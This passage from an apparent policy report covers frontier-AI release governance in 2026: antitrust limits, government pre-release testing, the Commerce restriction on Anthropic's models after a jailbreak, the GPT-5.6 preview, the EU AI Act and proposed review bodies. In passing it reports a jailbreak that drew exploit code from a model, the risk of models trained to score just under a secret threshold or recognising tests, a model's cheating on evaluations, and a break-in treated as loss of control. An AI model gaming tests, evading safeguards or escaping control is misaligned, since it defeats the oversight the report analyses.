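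In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, takes a milder view. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he argues that several legal routes already give companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

One such route is a business review letter, in which the DOJ tells a company whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Another is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that joint research is judged under the rule of reason and can reduce damages. Holland & Knight warns that the Act would only partly protect a pacing agreement. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt*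 (2026) describes the DOJ and FTC as still working on new ones in July.

Guidance and review letters commit only the agency that issues them. States and private plaintiffs can still sue, and a court may find the agency's view persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. On 18 September, the day after Woodward spoke, four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they seek triple damages and an injunction. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the alleged victims include paying subscribers.

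The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. The case may be weak, because the plaintiffs have cited no internal documents and executives who praise the same essay have not necessarily agreed to anything. It could still discourage cooperation, since a company that publicly asks whether a plan is legal may have the question quoted in a complaint.

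Informal encouragement from officials does not protect the companies either, because it is not an exemption. According to 李, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. The plaintiffs argue that no agency compelled the companies to act as they did.

European law could be stricter about information. EU officials can pursue competitors for a concerted practice or an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement, as Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains in a discussion of pricing software. The same principle could apply to a rival that learns a launch date during a review. No known EU guidance deals specifically with safety cooperation between AI developers. The European Commission's general guidelines of 2023 are more encouraging about standards, provided that participation is open, the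 procedure is transparent and compliance is voluntary. A scheme that made its standard compulsory would lose that reassurance. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the Commission has also adopted new guidance on how dominant companies exclude rivals. A large cloud provider would have to consider that guidance before it set conditions, even if it acted alone.

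US senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, reports that lawmakers have added it to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating at the start of December. As described, the exemption would make it safer for members to warn one another about a dangerous model, but would not let them agree on release dates or jointly cut off a developer that refuses review.

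## How governments test models before release today

A government can impose requirements on a developer that refuses to join a private scheme, but in the United States and Britain, official testing before release depends on the developer's consent. The European Commission can demand access to a model and order its withdrawal, but it doesn't approve releases in advance. The Trump administration says it doesn't approve them either, but its actions in the summer of 2026 led one company to withdraw two models and another to limit a launch.

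### CAISI's agreements

According to MeriTalk, CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, by which time it had renegotiated the first two to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

CAISI tests mainly for abilities that matter to national security, such as hacking and helping to make biological or chemical weapons. Developers often give it versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow tests in classified environments.

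CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, or about two a month since the first agreements. In its announcement, NIST didn't say how many took place before release and how many after, or whether any of them changed a launch, so the total is weak evidence of how much the testing achieves.

The agreements give CAISI little power. According to The Next Web, companies can withdraw at any time, and the office can neither compel a developer to hand over information nor block a release. No statute requires the tests, so a developer that discovered a dangerous ability in its own model could legally sell the model without letting CAISI test it. Some members of Congress have drafted bills to give the office a permanent legal basis, but none had passed when the May agreements came out.

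CAISI is also short of money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The Next Web put CAISI's staff at fewer than 200. The true number is probably far lower unless other budgets help, because $10 million split among 200 employees would be $50,000 each before paying for any computing.

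CAISI's leadership has been unstable. The White House removed Collin Burns, his successor Chris Fall resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. CAISI is also now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

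The office has also stopped publishing its results, which is a more serious change for outsiders. It released its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, but in August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. A developer can still learn from an unpublished test of its own model, but customers and rival developers can't, and outsiders can't check whether the developer fixed the problems the testers found.

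### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after weeks of infighting over how strict and how compulsory the testing should be. The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models".

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director sets the threshold after consulting other officials. This criterion is narrower than the usual one for a frontier model. It would exclude a model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking, and it could include a specialised hacking model well behind the general frontier.

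Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, these partners are meant to be organisations that could use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

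The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer that offered two days would be within the framework. The period runs up to the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. If the government received a model on 1 March and used all 30 days, the partners would get it on 31 March and the public would get it later.

Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers can't opt out of the NSA's part of the system, because the agency will maintain its benchmark and set the threshold whether or not they take part. But the order doesn't require developers to hand over unreleased models. If a developer declines, the NSA may have to wait until the model is on sale to test it.

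The order also contains a clause that rules out reading its section as authority for mandatory licensing or clearance of AI models. Officials have since described the clause too broadly, and one at the White House said that the order bars any such requirement. The clause doesn't stop officials from using powers they have under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department did so.

The White House said in August that it had finished the framework on time, but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies met in Washington on 4 August to go through the draft. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government has a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train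 a model to score just below the threshold. But officials could publish the procedure, including how long reviews take, who makes the decisions and what follows a bad result, without revealing the questions.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

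In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States or as an Anthropic employee. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both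 models for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Officials regularly send private letters of this type, for example to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but they had never used one to restrict every foreigner in the world, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

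The law probably does not reach that far. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and the case was still pending when the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

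Anthropic also disputed the danger. It found that all eight other models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the demonstration itself was harmless, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer. The test is less informative about what a skilled attacker could have done with the same technique on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

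Even so, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also interrupts more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had prompted the department to act, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

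On 26 June the department eased the restrictions by letting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to help government testers, and provide computing power for the tests.

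The dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would probably have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. Such a scale would also help a joint review, whose members would otherwise argue about severity with a launch at stake.

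### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

In late June, before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to offer the model only to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Sam Altman also discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

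This was a request, with no licence requirement behind it. OpenAI agreed to it less than two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's best models off the market, so it had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing. But fear may not be the only reason it agreed, since the same source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

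The preview began on 26 June. Officials approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure, arguing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it keeps the best tools from users, including the people who defend computer systems. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The general launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview started.

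Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports conflicting accounts of whether the government approved the launch. A source said that the administration had approved it, while a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official was right about the law, but OpenAI did hold back the general launch while the tests and meetings went on. Lutnick had also said that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

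| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The Commerce Department | Two White House offices |
| When | Three days after release | Before release |
| Authority | Export control law, in a novel use | None; a request |
| Stated or reported concern | A way past Fable 5's safeguards | Hacking ability similar to that of Mythos |
| Immediate result | Anthropic switched off both models for all users | OpenAI limited access to approved partners |
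| End of restrictions | 30 June, after a new classifier and further tests | 9 July, after further tests |
| Source | Mayer Brown; Anthropic | Axios; OpenAI |

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls the two cases "improvised regulation", which is fair. The government had no published standard for either decision, no deadline and no procedure for appeals. It moved fast, and in Anthropic's case it used legal force, which no private scheme could have done. But a developer preparing its next launch could not have told from these cases what score or fault would lead to a restriction.

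The request to OpenAI was also only about who outside the company could use GPT-5.6, so it did nothing to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside the company two days after the general launch.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

UK AISI is part of the British government's science and technology department. Like CAISI, it tests unreleased models by agreement and can't demand a model or stop a release. It has far more money than CAISI, about $80 million a year if the Associated Press' comparison is right, but it still had only three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6.

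The institute's 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models shows what a well-funded government tester can add. The institute found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, and it can give an unreleased model the same tasks. A developer considering holding a model back could then learn how dangerous the model is and roughly how long the delay would keep its hacking ability from the public. A single developer would struggle to make this comparison because it doesn't have the same access to its rivals' unreleased models.

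But the institute can't delay a release because of a worrying result. It can report the result to the developer and to British ministers, who have no licensing system for AI models through which to respond.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Union has gone further by putting its powers into law. The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and imposes extra duties on those that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

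The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can ask for access through an API or for deeper access, including to source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a demand risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

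In the EU, a developer that has met its duties can release a model without waiting for the Commission's approval. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice send the Commission a safety report at about the time of launch, but the Commission doesn't have to accept it before sales begin. Suppose a model goes on sale in June, officials start evaluating it in July, and they order its withdrawal in September. Customers will have had the model for three months, and if its weights are public, officials can't retrieve the copies.

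The Act is slower than the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic but much more predictable, because developers can read the grounds for action and the penalties in advance. It also applies to Moonshot, Meta and xAI if they put a model with systemic risk on the European market, whether or not they join a private scheme such as SAFA.

### The White House Accord

The American government's newest arrangement, the White House Accord, concerns how companies supervise themselves. Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and it has four layers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On 3 December the White House announced dates for putting the layers into practice, Reuters reported.

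| Layer | What the company should do | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't get into computer systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
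| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the company's staff and auditors, and ensure that problems get fixed | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The accord requires controls and audits but no review of each release. An auditor hired in December might confirm in March that a company's monitoring works, and the company could then release four new models by the summer without showing any of them to the auditor first. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes serious problems, but the accord doesn't require the committee to delay a launch until they are fixed.

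Controls inside a company can catch problems that a release review misses. Before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue despite an alarm. Under the accord, OpenAI should have a separate team that checks that staff act on such warnings. That would address the failure better than another test of the finished model, provided the team has the authority to stop an experiment.

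The external audit is the accord's weakest part. The National Law Review points out that the accord has no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The accord also sets no standards for auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and companies don't have to publish the results. A company could therefore hire a firm with little experience of frontier models, give it a narrow task and still meet the December deadline.

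That deadline came only four weeks after the White House announced it. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators and might give one of them the job. But METR's assignment at OpenAI, for example, covers a single large training run and would have to expand considerably before METR could judge the company's controls as a whole.

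## Proposals for a review body with legal authority

The White House Accord has no penalties, and the founders of SAFA plan to run it without government oversight. Several proposals from 2026 would give a reviewer legal authority. The proposals differ on who should run the tests and whether a developer should have to pass them before selling a model.

### What a law can add

A private scheme binds only the companies that join it, but Congress can require every developer in the American market to carry out reviews. In the earlier illustration, each member of a scheme lost 50 when a fourth developer skipped review. If a law required all four to carry out reviews, each would lose only 30.

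A company also can't escape a legal penalty by resigning. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for most violations and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. These are modest sums for the largest developers. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so the higher fine would cost it about 7% of its revenue while the violation lasted. Wilful defiance would also be a crime, which may worry executives more than the fine.

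Government testers can use intelligence about what hostile states and criminals are trying to do. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government testers, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, suggest a compromise in which a small group of cleared intelligence staff would help outside evaluators design better tests but not write them. CAISI already runs classified tests by agreement, so classified testing doesn't strictly need a new law. But a private body can't grant its own staff security clearances, and if it held unreleased models from every leading laboratory, it would become a prime target for spies.

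The government already has some power to stop a release, as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic showed, but its legal basis in that case was doubtful. A new law could settle who may use that power, on what evidence and for how long.

These powers reach some developers much better than others.

| Power | American developer | Foreign developer with American customers | Foreign developer with no American business |
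|---|---|---|---|
| Require a review | Yes | Yes, as a condition of sale | Only on paper |
| Impose penalties | Yes | Yes, if it has assets or income in the United States | Hard to enforce |
| Test with secret threat information | Before release | Before release, if officials trust the developer with the findings | After release |
| Stop a release | Yes, including open weights not yet published | In the American market only | No; officials could only restrict American hosts and businesses |

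An American standard could still influence developers elsewhere. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, notes that many countries' drug regulators rely heavily on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration. He adds that an American condition of sale would not affect a model that another government builds for its own military.

### Hassabis's plan

On 14 July 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic, Demis Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It calls for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator, with federal oversight and mostly industry funding. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above its thresholds would count as a frontier model, regardless of where it came from or whether its weights were open. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

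The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security tests. It would also look for deception and attempts to get round safeguards. Developers would help design the first tests, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis told Axios in an interview that he wanted independent experts to hold a majority on the board and the body to start work by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

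At first, developers would voluntarily share models "up to 30 days before release". Kahn describes this period as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's own wording sets no minimum. Once the tests proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

Hassabis does not specify who would decide when the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If the body decided for itself, the companies funding it could delay compulsory testing indefinitely by finding fault with the tests. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research organisation, told reporters that the plan needs a precise roadmap from voluntary to mandatory review. The plan also gives developers no way to appeal if they fail a test and think the test was wrong.

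The requirement would apply only to deployment, so it would not cover models that a developer uses internally. But Hassabis suggests the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

The Trump administration was reportedly considering a similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In March it had opposed creating a new federal body to write rules for AI in general, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). A private organisation that enforced industry standards would fit that position better than a new agency.

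### Amodei's principles and OpenAI's position

Amodei had already compared frontier models to aircraft in June. He wanted an agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could have a release "blocked or reversed" if the model did not meet high safety standards. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

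On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises them:

- Developers would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine it, and the government could block it if it was unsafe.
- Each company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more capable one.
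- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

These rules would start much earlier in a model's life than Hassabis's, and would have covered the research model in the Hugging Face case.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. An agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If every model had to wait 90 days before working on the next, this could happen at most four times a year, compared with 26 under the 14-day rule Anthropic has adopted for itself. Training also takes time, so the real numbers would be lower. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, still thinks the proposed periods are too short and would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement.

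Amodei wants the federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed in most areas. Zvi notes that Amodei also opposes any rule that would protect a company from liability merely because it had complied. Accounts of the essay do not cover who would pay for the testing or how a developer could appeal. Amodei calls his proposals "an early outline".

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for them. He points out that the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft from October, which would have let the government block a model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm. That is seriously inconsistent with the much broader power Amodei calls for in his essay. Anthropic could resolve the inconsistency by backing a bill that contains the five principles.

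OpenAI's position is less clear. ARI (2026), a Washington policy group, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that had published a blueprint for federal legislation by August. Common Dreams describes OpenAI's proposals as less detailed than Amodei's, with fewer explicit limits. Altman called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful", but that does not commit OpenAI to supporting a compulsory pass mark. During the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI objected to making government approval of each customer routine, but a company could oppose that and still support a test with published rules.

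### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it, and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Large developers, with at least $1 billion of spending on AI development and more than $50 million of revenue over the previous three years,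 would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. Very large developers, with at least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion of revenue over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license these verifiers, who could see unredacted records at any time. They would judge whether the developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. This standard leaves a lot of room for argument, because a developer that expects its model to cure diseases could claim that the benefits justify considerable danger.

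Developers would not need approval to release a model. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to federal court in Washington.

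An order requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in as a loss of control, but the Secretary probably could not have restricted the model without evidence that much greater harm was likely.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats publishing a model's weights as a possible "substantial modification" of the model. A developer that first sold access through an API might therefore have to publish a new report before or when it released the weights. The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a model could be as dangerous as those the bill was written for and still fall below the threshold.

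The bill would stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, such as those in California, New York and Illinois. This conflicts with Amodei's wish for a federal floor.

On 10 November, Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill much closer to a compulsory release review. Their American AI Security Act would require developers to give unreleased models to the NSA for 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a framework in which independent auditors would check that developers met federal safeguards before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

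| | Hassabis's plan | Amodei's principles | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above benchmark thresholds, from any country, open or closed | Advanced models, including in training and internal use | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; duties grow with the developer's size | "Covered" models, before first release and after major changes |
| Tester | Standards body with federal agencies and national laboratories | Independent testers and embedded evaluators | Licensed private verifiers, for very large developers | NSA |
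| Funding | Mostly industry | Not specified in published accounts | The developer hires its verifier | Not specified in published accounts |
| Power to block | A model must pass before US deployment, once the tests prove reliable | Government could block an unsafe model | Emergency orders of up to 45 and 90 days | Developer must generally carry out NSA recommendations before release |
| Appeal | None described | Not specified in published accounts | Hearing, then federal court | Not specified in published accounts |
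| Source | Hassabis | Common Dreams | Rep. Trahan's office | MeriTalk |

### How FINRA works and why AI is different

FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American brokerages and is funded by their fees. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join. FINRA examines its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. The SEC, a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. A firm that disagrees with the SEC's ruling can go to court. Membership of SAFA would be voluntary, and no public agency would oversee it.

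FINRA has a reputation for leniency, even though the SEC oversees it. Its former enforcement chief Brad Bennett has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. According to Kahn, FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" but did not label any in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that it thought qualified. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding misconduct, but FINRA would look lenient even if far fewer brokerages qualified.

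FINRA's rules require public members to outnumber industry members on its board. Nguyen and colleagues doubt this is enough, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest of their own. They compare an AI body funded by developers to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They propose that only money from outside the industry fund the work of defining what counts as safe, while developers pay for shared testing equipment. Developers would also have to commit both money and access for several years, so that they could not withdraw either after a bad result. FINRA has thousands of member brokerages and can lose one without much effect on its budget, but if five AI developers shared a body's costs equally, each could threaten to withdraw a fifth of its funding.

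Expulsion can end a brokerage's business because it needs a licence to operate. Training an AI model requires no licence, so a developer expelled by a standards body could carry on as before unless Congress required developers to earn the body's pass mark.

FINRA's examiners also have settled rules to apply. They can compare a client's account with the broker's records and see whether money is missing. An AI reviewer has to estimate harm that hasn't happened yet, with tests that experts still dispute. If a law had limited models' time horizons to 100 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol was legal would have depended on how METR counted the model's cheating.

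For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues propose certifying a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than a single version of a model. This would also help with models that change after release. But a developer with good procedures can still produce a dangerous model, and a body that certified only procedures would have no direct reason to stop that model's release.

### Rules that suit large companies

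Regulation usually costs small companies proportionately more. A $20 million review would take 0.4% of a company's revenue if it earned $5 billion, but 40% if it earned $50 million. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that when only companies with large legal teams can follow the rules, incumbents get to write them and shut everyone else out.

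Trump was suspicious for a different reason. In September he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). One answer, based on Le Pogam's argument, is that the rules might hurt the leaders' challengers more than the leaders themselves.

David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, has generally opposed technology regulation and anything like a licensing system. But he saw merit in Hassabis's plan and preferred it to direct federal regulation. He may be less worried about testing than about officials deciding who can enter the market, although requiring models to pass the tests would come close to the licensing he opposes.

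Supporters reply that their rules would leave small companies alone. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the bill covers only the handful of companies developing the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). According to Lawfare, Amodei has also repeatedly argued for lighter rules for companies that aren't at the frontier.

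This answers the objection for most start-ups, but not for those that catch up with the leaders, the start-ups incumbents have most reason to fear. Under Hassabis's plan, a start-up would face its first review when it built a model good enough to compete with Google's. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by basing its strictest duties on money as well as computing. But a developer that built an equally dangerous model for $900 million would have no verifier and no annual audit. Lawmakers could instead apply the same safety test to every frontier model and use public money to pay for small developers' reviews.

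### Political misuse

An official who can stop a dangerous model can also stop a model for other reasons, such as to punish a company that has criticised the president. Le Pogam objects that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it. The administration gave grounds for this worry when it removed a CAISI director over his ties to Anthropic. ARI wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria. Two well-documented cases in the summer hardly justify "regularly", but the criteria were indeed unspecified.

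A law could also restrain officials who already intervene without clear rules. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5, Anthropic had no set procedure for challenging the decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have had to state the basis for an order and the conditions for lifting it, defend the order at a hearing, and send it to Congress.

These protections might still come too late to help a developer. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and could last 45 days. The median lead of a top model is 49 days, so a developer could win its case and still lose almost all of its lead. The bill would also make its process the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but the letter to Anthropic relied on export control law. A future Secretary might use that law again to avoid the hearing.

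Officials could also favour a company by ignoring a danger. The FRONTIER Act gives a developer the right to challenge an order, but its summary describes no similar right for members of the public who think the Secretary should have issued one. Favouritism would be easier to spot if the review body published its test results and most of its board members were independent.

### Weak expertise and false assurance

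CAISI is short of money, and most of the people best able to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. A legal duty to submit models would not by itself give the testers more staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about a proposed framework that would require CAISI to test every frontier model but would not let it block a release. Developers could release their models if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the capacity to test models in time.

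One remedy is to let private verifiers compete. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy group Fathom, argues that the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules, but that a market of verifiers accountable for real outcomes could keep up. However, developers could choose the most lenient verifier, much as issuers of securities could choose a generous rating agency. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this. It requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned the developer and recommended a fix. This should deter some leniency, but serious failures are rare, so a careless verifier might keep its licence for years. The institute suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, a government tester could be faster and more independent than a new market of private ones.

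Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think even a capable tester would fail. They argue that nobody yet knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, and that companies could carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". They are right that a pass would be weak evidence about subtle misbehaviour, especially if the model recognised the tests. But testers can measure some dangers fairly well, such as whether a model exploits known software flaws, and it would still be useful to stop a model that clearly fails.

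### Delay and competition with China

The American AI Security Act would give the NSA up to 60 days to review a model, which is longer than the median lead. If the government did not finish in time, the developer could deploy the model anyway. This would protect developers from a slow agency, but the most complicated models, which take longest to test, would also be the most likely to be deployed without a completed review.

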